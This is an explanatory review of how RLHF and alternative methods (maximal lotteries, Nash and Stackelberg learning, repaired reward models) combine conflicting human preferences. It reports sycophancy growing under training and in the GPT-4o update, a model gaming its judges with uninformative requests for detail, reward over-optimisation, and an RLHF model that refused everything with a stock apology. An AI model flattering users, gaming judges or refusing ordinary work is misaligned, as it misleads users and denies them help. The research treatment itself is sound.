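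Even there, the preferences may not come directly from people. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes how developers replace the human labeller with an AI judge, which is much cheaper but can have its own biases and be overconfident. Another approach uses a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a language model assesses a response on each criterion and the training system combines the results into one score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubrics, generative judges and programmatic checks all matter in large-scale training.

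Two recipes from 2026 keep only part of the original procedure. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) separates tasks with verifiable rewards from tasks without them, and uses a learned judge that compares pairs of responses for the second group. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage called RLHF but collects no new human labels for it. A publicly available reward model scores all the responses, so human preferences enter only through whatever data trained that model.

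A model's skill in mathematics or programming is almost no evidence of whether RLHF combines preferences well, because when a program checks the answers, there is no disagreement to settle. The question remains for open-ended requests, although whoever trains the AI judge or decides how much each rubric item counts may now settle some of the disagreement.

### Why a win rate favours the Borda winner

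One possible explanation for RLHF's success despite the failed axioms is that the usual evaluation measures what the training optimises. Suppose a model with policy $\pi$ competes against a fixed field of responses $\mu$, such as the outputs of a baseline model. If identical responses count as a tie worth half a win, its win rate is

$$W(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[B_\mu(y)\big]$$

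Here $B_\mu(y)$ is the Borda score of response $y$ when the alternatives come from $\mu$. The win rate is therefore the average Borda score of the model's responses, and a model maximizes its win rate by always giving the response with the highest Borda score.

The idealised reward model from the previous section ranks responses by their Borda scores against the responses that labellers compared. If the evaluation compares outputs against the same mix of responses, RLHF with strong optimisation approaches the best achievable win rate. A method that picked a different response to satisfy Condorcet consistency could not score higher, and would normally score lower.

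InstructGPT's evaluation came fairly close to this situation, because most of its training comparisons were between outputs of supervised models and the baseline was also a supervised model. *Step 3.5 Flash* comes even closer, because the judge compares each response with a fixed reference response and the estimated win rate is the reward.

In the colour example, RLHF approaches "always red" under strong optimisation, while the majority axioms favour "always blue". The table gives each policy's win rates against various opponents.

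| Opponent | Always red | Always blue |
|---|---|---|
| Always green | 100% | 60% |
| Each colour equally often | 63% | 57% |
| The RLHF model at $\lambda = 1$ | 52% | 56% |
| Always red | 50% | 60% |
| Always blue | 40% | 50% |

"Always red" looks like the better model against the uniform field, although blue beats red by 60 to 40 when people compare them directly. Red has the higher win rate only when green makes up more than a fifth of the responses. Green stands for an answer that is nobody's favourite, and an untuned model presumably gives many such answers. A weak baseline therefore favours red in this example, and a stronger one favours blue.

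So a test that compares an RLHF model directly with a model trained to follow majorities could reveal the failure. Another common test, which measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response a labeller chose, could also reveal it. In the colour example, the Bradley-Terry ranking matches 67% of choices, while the majority ranking matches 73%. No ranking can do better than one that matches the majority on every pair.

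This signal would be easy to miss in practice. Without several people's judgements of each pair, researchers can't tell how accurate the best possible ranking would be. An accuracy of about 72%, like that of the InstructGPT reward models, could reflect overruled majorities, limited data or noise. The Bradley-Terry loss, which researchers also monitor, is even less informative. In the colour example, it averages 0.560 per comparison for the best fit and 0.565 for the best scores that rate blue and red equally.

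This explains why a failed axiom could go unnoticed, but not why people like the trained models so much. InstructGPT had an 85% win rate over GPT-3. If a majority preferred InstructGPT's answer in only a share $s$ of the comparisons, the overall win rate could be at most $s + (1-s)/2$. A majority therefore preferred InstructGPT in at least 70% of cases, however people's disagreements were distributed. The improvement was real by the majority's standard and not a product of how researchers averaged the votes. The figure doesn't show whether some third answer would have beaten InstructGPT's.

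Halpern and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that reward-based methods have done well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. If nearly everyone prefers a correct, clear answer to a rambling one, the Borda rule and majority voting give the same result, so it doesn't matter which of them the evaluation resembles.

### Public leaderboards have the same property

Developers also compare their models on public leaderboards. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Chatbot Arena combines these votes by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, just as RLHF does, though it ranks whole models rather than single responses. The leaderboard is therefore not a fully independent check on RLHF. If the site draws the two models in each comparison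 independently from one distribution, the top-ranked model is the Borda winner.

If a leaderboard had three models, one that always answered red, one blue and one green, it would therefore put red first, even though most users would choose blue over red. Gölz and colleagues look at average utility rather than majorities, and prove that the top-ranked model could deliver much less of it than some lower-ranked model. Social choice theorists call this kind of loss distortion.

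Gölz and colleagues also warn that the ranking is highly sensitive to which models the site pairs, and that Chatbot Arena deliberately gives extra comparisons to new and highly ranked models. In the worst cases they construct, uneven pairing removes any limit on the loss. But it doesn't always hurt the majority. In the colour example, blue overtakes red once users compare those two more than twice as often as either other pair. They leave open the empirical question of whether the real site's pairing helps or hurts, and whether the Copeland rule or maximal lotteries would rank models more accurately.

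Unlike a win rate against one baseline, a leaderboard collects votes between its leading models. The single score doesn't show whether some model beats every other one directly but isn't ranked first, but anyone with access to the full record could check.

### Which known failures come from combining preferences?

Most of RLHF's well-documented failures don't come from the way it combines people's preferences, so they aren't evidence that the voting axioms matter. A failure with that cause would occur only when people disagree, and it would disappear if the method settled their disagreement differently. The reversal of red and blue meets both conditions.

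The clearest case is *over-optimisation*, in which training pushes the language model towards poor responses that the reward model scores too highly. The KL penalty is meant to limit this problem, which would arise even if one perfectly consistent person supplied all the labels.

Labels can also carry a bias that most labellers share. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model had learned to reward it too. The labellers may have agreed with one another in this case.

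*Sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong, is a more serious example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how it grows during training. Suppose the user's prompt contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees with it. After training with KL coefficient $\lambda$, the probability of agreeing changes by

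$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z}$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the reference policy's agreeing responses, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over its correcting responses, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. Sycophancy increases whenever $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that the change is small if the reference policy was already nearly certain to respond one way or the other.

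Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each of them half the time, and 60% of labellers prefer the one that agrees with the user. The trained model then agrees 60% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$, so lowering $\lambda$ can turn a modest bias in the labels into almost universal behaviour.

No majority axiom fails in this example. With two responses, the Borda rule is the same as majority voting, and a majority prefers the sycophantic answer, so any Condorcet-consistent method would also rank it first. Shapira and colleagues' central result about biased labels shows the same thing more generally. It assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the population correctly, so the fitted reward satisfies every majority axiom, as the previous section explained, but sycophancy can still grow.

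The experiments support the optimisation part of the argument. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the reward scores predicted, sampling more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers did not examine the original labels, so the experiments don't show that labellers caused the bias in those reward models, though the researchers cite earlier work that found people more likely to prefer responses matching a user's beliefs.

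On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs.

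The GPT-4o case is good evidence that an evaluation can miss the same flaw as the training. Users' approval had shaped the model, and OpenAI then took it as a sign that the model was ready. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and the other automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive results.

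The GPT‑4o sycophancy episode is much weaker evidence about voting. OpenAI suspected that the balance between its reward signals had shifted, which is a problem of combining criteria rather than combining different people's preferences. Nothing in its account suggests that most users preferred a less sycophantic answer and that the reward model scored the sycophantic one higher anyway. OpenAI came closer to the problem of disagreement in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

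*Preference collapse* does involve disagreement. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term for cases where the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. They trace it to the KL penalty. When two responses compete, the trained model's odds between them are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

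if the reward reproduces people's preferences exactly. Only with $\lambda = 1$ and an even-handed reference policy do the model's odds always match the population's. If 60% of people prefer A but the reference policy gives it only a tenth of the probability, the trained model answers A about 14% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 87% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. The reference policy can thus suppress even the majority's choice.

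In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao, Li and colleagues found that the reference model often strongly favoured one of two sampled responses, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. They suspected that differences in length were responsible, since the probability of a text generally falls exponentially as it gets longer. Very uneven odds between two particular texts are therefore hard to interpret. They don't establish that the model has dropped a minority's view, because many wordings can express the same opinion.

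Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model's probabilities match the reward model's preferences. The pure version failed to produce natural text with OPT-1.3B because it no longer kept the model close to ordinary language. A modified version, which keeps the KL penalty for responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability, reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. However, a model that matches the reward model can still fail to match people when the reward is itself a compromise. In the colour example, the model would answer red 51% of the time, although only 40% of people rank red first.

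Preference collapse also differs from violating a majority axiom, and is in some ways the opposite problem. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a model that always answers A satisfies the majority but ignores everyone else. A model that matched people's preferences would answer B 40% of the time. When the reference policy suppresses the majority's choice, the reward model still ranks the responses correctly, so the problem comes from the last stage of training.

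A failure to follow the majority would probably attract much less attention than any of these problems. Users can recognise flattery or nonsense in a single conversation, but someone who prefers blue and receives red still gets a reasonable answer, and can't tell that most other people would also have preferred blue. The lack of complaints about overruled majorities is therefore weak evidence that RLHF rarely overrules them.

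## Do methods that satisfy the axioms train better models?

To test whether overruled majorities matter, researchers could train one model with RLHF and another, on the same comparisons, with a method that always respects a majority winner, then ask people which model's answers they prefer. An absence of complaints isn't enough to settle the question. Several suitable methods exist. Some compare responses directly instead of giving each a reward score, while others keep a reward model but train it differently.

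### Maximal lotteries

The best-known alternative to a reward score is a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. It comes from a voting rule that Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn developed in 1984. To find one, we start from the *margin matrix* $M$, whose entry $M_{yz}$ is the number of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the number who prefer $z$ to $y$. In the colour example, the matrix is:

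| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Red** | −1 | 0 | +5 |
| **Green** | −1 | −5 | 0 |

Now imagine a game in which two players each name a colour without seeing the other's choice. The first player receives the margin in the row of their own colour and the column of the opponent's, and the second player pays it. Either player may choose at random. A lottery $\pi$ is maximal if it never loses on average, whatever lottery $\pi'$ the opponent uses:

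$$\sum_{y,z} \pi(y)\,M_{yz}\,\pi'(z) \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every } \pi'$$

The game is the same for both players, so each can guarantee an average payoff of at least zero. If both play maximal lotteries, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. A linear program can compute a maximal lottery efficiently when the list of responses is short enough to write down.

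A player who always names blue never loses, because the margin is 0 against blue and +1 against either other colour. A lottery that gives red and green a combined probability of $q$ loses to "always blue" by $q$ votes on average. So the only maximal lottery picks blue with certainty. The same argument works for any Condorcet winner, so the rule satisfies Condorcet consistency and majority consistency. Pairwise majority consistency doesn't apply, because the rule returns a lottery rather than a ranking.

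Ana, Bob and Carla's votes form a cycle in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by one vote. A lottery over the colours is maximal only if no single colour beats it. Red beats the lottery if blue is more likely than green, blue beats it if green is more likely than red, and green beats it if red is more likely than blue. No colour beats the lottery only if each has a probability of one third.

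The result is less intuitive when the groups differ in size. Suppose 40% of people share Ana's ranking, 35% share Bob's and 25% share Carla's. Majorities still form a cycle: red beats blue by 50 points, blue beats green by 30 and green beats red by 20. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery gives green 50%, red 30% and blue 20%. Green gets the highest probability although only 35% of people rank it first. The Borda rule would choose red. The majority axioms don't determine which of these results is better.

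A single Condorcet winner may seem unlikely when the number of possible responses is practically unlimited. Maura-Rivero and colleagues answer this objection by considering any response in the *Smith set* adequate. This set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, it might contain many good summaries that people rank in conflicting ways.

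### Training a model towards the equilibrium

A language model can't fill in a margin matrix for every possible text. *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) instead trains the model towards the equilibrium of the game

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; z \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

where the payoff is the chance of being preferred. If nobody is indifferent, the margin as a fraction of the voters is $2P(y \succ z) - 1$. Doubling a payoff and subtracting a constant doesn't change the best strategies, so the solution is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this also holds with indifferent people, provided that they choose between the two responses at random. In practice developers usually add a KL penalty to the game, which changes its equilibrium.

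RLHF approaches the best win rate against a fixed mix of responses. The Nash objective replaces this mix with the strongest possible opponent, so a response can't improve its score by beating weak alternatives.

One way to train for this objective is self-play. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is the average share of people who prefer it to the other samples. This reward is still a Borda score, but the alternatives come from the model and change as it improves. In the colour example, if the model starts by giving all three colours equally often, red scores highest at first because a third of the samples it is compared with are green. Training then makes green rarer, and once green falls below a fifth of the model's answers, blue scores higher than red and begins to gain on it. A run that stopped too early could end with mostly red, as RLHF does.

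Cycles may also prevent training from settling, as the model keeps shifting toward whichever response beats the one it currently produces most often. The usual convergence guarantees for such methods apply to the average of all the policies produced during training, not necessarily to the last one. A developer who keeps only the final model may therefore not get the lottery that the theory describes.

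### Experiments with colours and summaries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, for its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 artificial comparisons, drawing two colours and one member of an imagined population for each. They then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with a self-play method.

In the five-person colour example, RLHF gave nearly all the probability to red, while self-play gave nearly all of it to blue. When the researchers removed green, both methods chose blue. In the three-person cycle, self-play returned each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF always returned green, an arbitrary choice that probably came from small errors in the reward.

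The two methods also differed in other ways. The self-play model trained for 30 epochs and the RLHF model for 4. Self-play used the exact vote shares from the dataset as feedback, while RLHF used a learned reward model. In the self-play run, the researchers also added an incentive for varied answers and made 10% of each training batch an even mix of the three colours. These differences probably don't explain why RLHF chose red, since the Borda theorem predicts that choice. The even split in the cycle is weaker evidence for self-play, because an incentive for variety also favours equal probabilities.

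The researchers built the data to produce the failures, and nobody judged the quality of any answers. The experiment shows that a real training run can reproduce the reversal, but not how often reversals occur with ordinary prompts.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe two earlier tests of Nash learning on real text. In both, models learned to write summaries, and the language model PaLM 2 judged them. In the original work on Nash learning, by Munos and colleagues (2023), the Nash method outperformed an RLHF baseline. A model that directly compared two summaries agreed with human ratings more often than a reward model did. In the second, by Calandriello and colleagues (2024), a method called Online IPO produced better summaries than RLHF.

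Neither dataset was designed to contain cycles, so these results are closer to ordinary use. But a model that sees two summaries side by side may judge them better just because it can compare details. Online IPO also gathers feedback on new responses during training, which could improve a model under any aggregation rule, whereas direct preference optimisation, one of the methods it was compared with, normally learns from a fixed dataset.

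### A preference model that can represent cycles

A cleaner test would use the same training procedure twice and change only the model of people's preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, came close to this. Their General Preference Model gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, with two numbers of fixed overall length, every response is a point on a circle at some angle $\theta$, and the strength of the preference for $y$ over $z$ is

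$$s(y \succ z) = \sin(\theta_y - \theta_z)$$

The logistic function turns this strength, after scaling, into the predicted share of people who prefer one response to the other. If green is at 0°, blue at 120° and red at 240°, then red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, all by the same amount. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any set of pairwise preferences, and it includes the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. It also processes each response only once, whereas a model that takes two responses together as input has to process every pair.

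The researchers first tested the General Preference Model on data built to contain cycles. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rated responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and looked for sets of responses where, for example, A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C was more honest than A. Each of their four datasets contained between 216 and 363 such cases. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, compared with 50% to 62.9% for the Bradley-Terry model.

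Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. However, no single ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle right, so scores of about 62% are close to the maximum of 67%. The cycles appeared because the researchers changed the criterion from one comparison to the next, so they don't show that groups of people have cyclic preferences about real answers.

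The next test used RewardBench, a standard benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Both kinds of preference model learned from the same roughly 80,000 comparisons. When built on a model with 2 billion parameters, the best General Preference Model scored 82.3% and Bradley-Terry scored 74.9%. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. These gains are hard to attribute to modeling cycles, because a single score per response is enough to order two responses correctly. The extra numbers may instead have made the model easier to train, or the researchers' other changes, such as rescaling its outputs, may have helped.

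Finally, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B with each preference model, using two self-play methods, SPPO and their own GPO. Training ran for three rounds with each preference model and used new samples in every round, so neither had an advantage from online sampling or extra iterations. GPT-4-turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of ordinary instructions, by comparing each answer with one of its own. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a *length-controlled* one, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The table shows the results after the third round, with Bradley-Terry first and the General Preference Model second.

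| Training method and size of preference model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | 17% |
| GPO, 2 billion | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | 20% |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | 22% |
| GPO, 8 billion | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | 65% |

The General Preference Model had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled rate in all four cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it favours comprehensive answers, which the length correction may penalise unfairly. If so, the benefit depends on whether people want the longer answers. When the researchers adjusted GPO to account for length, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the length-controlled rates after one round were nearly equal, at 45.55% for the General Preference Model and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry.

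The number of rounds mattered more than the choice of preference model. With SPPO and the smaller Bradley-Terry model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 32.0% after the first round to 40.0% after the third. If a comparison gave only one method extra rounds, readers could easily mistake this gain for the effect of a better voting rule.

### Answering first and answering second

A maximal lottery can be inconvenient when people want consistent answers, since it may respond differently each time someone asks. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this by making the players take turns. A *Leader* answers the prompt, and a *Follower* reads that answer and tries to produce one that people would prefer. Without any penalties, the Leader's objective is

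$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\min_{y'} P(y \succ y')\Big]$$

The Leader therefore chooses the response that gets the largest share of the vote against its strongest opponent. In the colour example it chooses blue, because the Follower's best reply is to repeat blue and tie. Red would get only 40% against its strongest opponent, and green would get nothing. In the cycle with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the Leader always chooses red, which gets 40% against its strongest opponent, compared with 35% for green and 25% for blue.

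The Follower is useful when a person can ask for another answer. In the evenly split cycle, it moves to the colour that beats the previous one, so a user sees all three colours within three answers. Three independent draws from the maximal lottery would include the user's favourite only 70% of the time.

For their main experiment, the researchers used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They treated these five qualities as voters, each represented by a separate reward model, and counted lower complexity and verbosity as better. They didn't select cyclic cases, but 57% of the prompts had at least one cycle among the 20 responses compared. These cycles reflect conflicts between criteria, as judged by imperfect reward models, and not necessarily between people.

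They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, for 1,000 steps each with RLHF, Nash learning and their own method. The five artificial voters then judged the results. The Nash model won 60.7% of its comparisons with the RLHF model, and the Leader won 61.3%. The Leader and the Nash model were practically tied. The Follower did better, winning 65.6% of its comparisons with the RLHF model and 59.4% with the Nash model, but it had the advantage of revising a first answer.

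We can learn little about the majority axioms from these figures, because the RLHF model had broken down and answered everything with the same apology for being unable to discuss politics. The voters still preferred it to the original model 59% of the time, mainly because the reply was short and simple. The RLHF model had also learned from the average of the five reward scores, not from a Bradley-Terry fit to the five voters' choices, so the experiment didn't test the Borda rule. The judges were also the same artificial voters that had trained the Nash model and the Leader, which gave those two an advantage.

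A method that respects majorities can also exploit judges that are a poor substitute for people. In one run with a larger model, the Stackelberg method won 85% of its comparisons with the original model by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail.

Pásztor and colleagues also tried their method at a more realistic size, starting from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. A much larger model compared pairs of answers during training, and GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. The Leader's length-controlled win rate was 35.0%, slightly above the 33.4% of a version that other developers had trained with direct preference optimisation. Its raw win rate was much lower, 25.6% against 40.2%. Both versions started from the same model and used the same prompts. But their feedback came from different models, and only the Leader learned from its own new responses,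 so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

### Keeping the reward model

Other researchers have tried to repair the reward model instead of removing it. When every response can have a separate score, one simple repair is to replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule. Repairs are harder when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, because there may be no weights that produce the desired ranking.

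Ge and colleagues showed that ordinary training can then violate even a unanimous preference, and proposed a rule based on Copeland scores. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it tries the remaining responses in order of their Copeland scores and accepts the first one that some set of weights can put there without changing the places already filled or contradicting a unanimous preference. The unanimity condition is necessary because Copeland scores ignore the size of each majority. If the weights can't satisfy every majority, a rule using only these scores might violate a unanimous one.

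The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, assuming each person's ranking can be represented by some set of weights. In Ge and colleagues' example with six responses, it returns the majority's ranking and puts $c'$ above $c$, as everyone wants. But it requires the majority's choice for every pair, which real datasets rarely provide. Ge and colleagues presented it as a theoretical result and didn't train a language model with it.

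A second approach changes the data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that more complex reward models don't necessarily help, because a reward that is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network of limited size can still contradict unanimous preferences. The paper then returns to linear rewards and considers which comparisons the training data contains. Each comparison corresponds to an arrow from one response's features to the other's. The arrow's direction determines who prefers which response, and its length affects how much the comparison counts in the loss. Comparisons with long arrows, or with arrows that point in a common direction, can therefore outweigh a unanimous preference between two similar responses.

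If the arrows point in all directions equally often and have the same length, training satisfies Pareto optimality for every linear reward fitted to at least two people with different preferences. Rescaling the feature differences can make the arrows equally long, and giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions might make up for uneven coverage. The paper proposes this reweighting as future work. It doesn't show that the method works on real data, and it includes no tests on a language model.

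This repair protects unanimous preferences, but even in the ideal case it doesn't satisfy pairwise majority consistency, so it can overrule a majority. The paper questions whether it should satisfy this axiom. Suppose a share $p$ of people want the reward to point in one direction and the rest want another. The axiom requires the reward to switch completely from one direction to the other as $p$ passes 50%, although a gradual compromise may be more sensible.

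Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, took a third approach. They added an individual correction, or *slack*, to each response's linear reward:

$$r(y) = \theta_1\phi_1(y) + \theta_2\phi_2(y) + \dots + \varepsilon_y$$

A linear program then finds the smallest total slack that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous and majority preference. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward must rank the second response between the other two. If the majority prefers the second response to both, slack must be added to its reward. When the feature's weight is 1, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so a slack of slightly more than 1 is enough.

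If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them but keeps all the unanimous ones. A Condorcet winner loses to no other alternative, so it can't be part of a cycle, and the method never has to drop the winner's victories. The complete reward satisfies Pareto optimality and all three majority axioms, with no assumptions about people's preferences or the features.

But the slack exists only for responses in the training data, so a new response is scored by the linear part alone, which may violate the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore designed a second program that also penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong. On a real dataset that recorded individual annotators' choices, its linear reward violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry reward. The program was designed to reduce these violations, so the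 result doesn't show that a language model trained with the reward would give better answers.

### How much could a better rule gain?

None of these experiments changed only the aggregation rule and then asked people to compare the resulting models. The test of the General Preference Model came closest. It showed no consistent benefit on ordinary instructions after controlling for length, which is some evidence that failing the axioms does little harm there. However, each result came from a single AI judge, either GPT-4-turbo or GPT-4o-mini, which is a poor test of how to settle disagreements between people. If the judge's preferences are fairly consistent, there are few conflicting majorities for a better rule to handle.

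Any gain may also be too small for most experiments to detect. In the exercise by Noothigattu and colleagues, with three responses and uniformly drawn vote shares, the Condorcet winner lost first place in one case out of twelve when all pairs were compared equally often. In those cases, it beat the response that replaced it by an average of only 56% to 44%, because narrow majorities are easier to outweigh. If the two methods chose the same answer everywhere else, a model that always gave the Condorcet winner would win about 50.5% of its comparisons with an RLHF model. Researchers would need roughly 37,000 independent votes for that difference from 50% to reach two standard errors.

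Real prompts could be quite different from this exercise. With longer lists of responses, the Borda rule can overrule much larger majorities, and reversals may be more common on contested questions. But the calculation suggests that the wins of 60% or more in the Stackelberg experiment came mostly from something other than the voting rule. With five voters, the smallest possible majority is 3 to 2, so reversals of 3-to-2 majorities would have to occur on nearly every prompt to produce wins that large.

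The available comparisons therefore don't show that failing the axioms makes models worse on ordinary data. They suggest that any effect on average quality is smaller than the effect of answer length or extra training rounds. A small average effect could still include a large loss on the few prompts where people want different things. To detect such a loss, researchers would need to choose those prompts deliberately and collect several people's votes on the same pairs of answers.

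## Does having one labeller per comparison explain the success?

Developers rarely collect several people's votes on the same pair of answers, because every extra vote costs money. Xiao and colleagues argue that this practice explains why RLHF works despite failing the axioms. If only one person labels each pair, the data for that pair contain no 60–40 split to average, and the fitted reward satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. The argument is mathematically right, apart from a small gap that is easy to close, but it is much weaker as an explanation, because the theorem is about the majority of recorded labels, and with one label per pair that majority is a single person's choice.

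### All-or-nothing labels turn the Borda rule into the Copeland rule

The theorem concerns a single prompt and a finite list of responses whose scores can be set independently. It assumes that every pair of responses has exactly one label. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. If one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model ranks it first. If the labels form a consistent order, the reward model reproduces that order.

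The proof reuses the equation behind the Borda theorem, in which the best-fitting reward predicts the right average win rate for each response. With one label per pair, the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ can only be 1 or 0. Adding these shares over all rivals therefore counts the comparisons that $y$ won. If $w(y)$ is that count, the equation becomes

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(z)\big) = w(y)$$

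By the same argument as before, a response with more wins has a higher reward. The number of wins is also the Copeland score, so the Borda and Copeland rules agree on these data. Among $n$ responses, one that wins all its comparisons has $n-1$ wins, while every other response has lost at least once and so has at most $n-2$. If the labels form a consistent order, the win counts run from $n-1$ down to 0, and the rewards rank the responses in that order.

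The proof of the one-label theorem has a gap in the case that matters, because a response that wins every comparison has no finite best score. Nobody seems to have pointed this out in print. The Borda theorem has the same problem, and the same small penalty on the squares of the scores solves it here. Training also treats a single all-or-nothing label as a certainty, so a pair that divides people 51 to 49 can end up with as large a reward gap as a pair on which everyone agrees.

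Xiao and colleagues add that Pareto optimality and majority consistency still fail under their assumption, although a rule that satisfies Condorcet consistency normally satisfies majority consistency too. That implication fails here because the two axioms refer to different things. The Condorcet winner is the response that won all its labels, whereas the majority winner is the response that a majority would rank first, which can't be inferred from labels on separate pairs. In the colour example, three people out of five rank blue first, but blue loses to red if one of the other two happens to label that pair. Pareto optimality fails because every verdict is trivially unanimous when each pair has one label, and if the labels form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them. In their appendix, Xiao and colleagues describe both axioms as not well defined for such incomplete data, which is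 probably more accurate than saying that they fail.

### Voting on each pair before training

If several people do label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote first and training only on the result. Their modified loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y \succ z) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

where the term in bold equals 1 if most labellers prefer $y$ to $z$ and 0 otherwise. Each pair now contributes one all-or-nothing label, so the reward again follows the Copeland rule, which puts blue first in the colour example.

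When every labeller gives a complete ranking, this loss satisfies all three majority axioms and Pareto optimality. Pareto optimality holds for the same reason as under the Borda rule.

With the modified loss, however, the reward no longer reflects how large each majority was. If we fit the reward model to the colour example using this loss and a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores, it predicts that 85% of people prefer blue to red, 85% prefer red to green and 97% prefer blue to green. The true figures are 60%, 100% and 60%, so the predictions are off by 25, 15 and 37 points. The ordinary fit put the wrong colour first, but each of its predictions was off by only 18 points.

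Recording only the winner can also hide how acceptable people find the loser. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts for which three annotators judged the responses. At least two annotators accepted more than one response on 79.4% of the prompts, and exactly one response had that much support on only 19.6%. Counting only the winners produced the order A, B, C, while counting every response with majority support produced B, A, C. The annotators judged acceptability rather than voting on pairs, but a majority label can hide the same information because it records one response as the loser even if most people would have been content with it.

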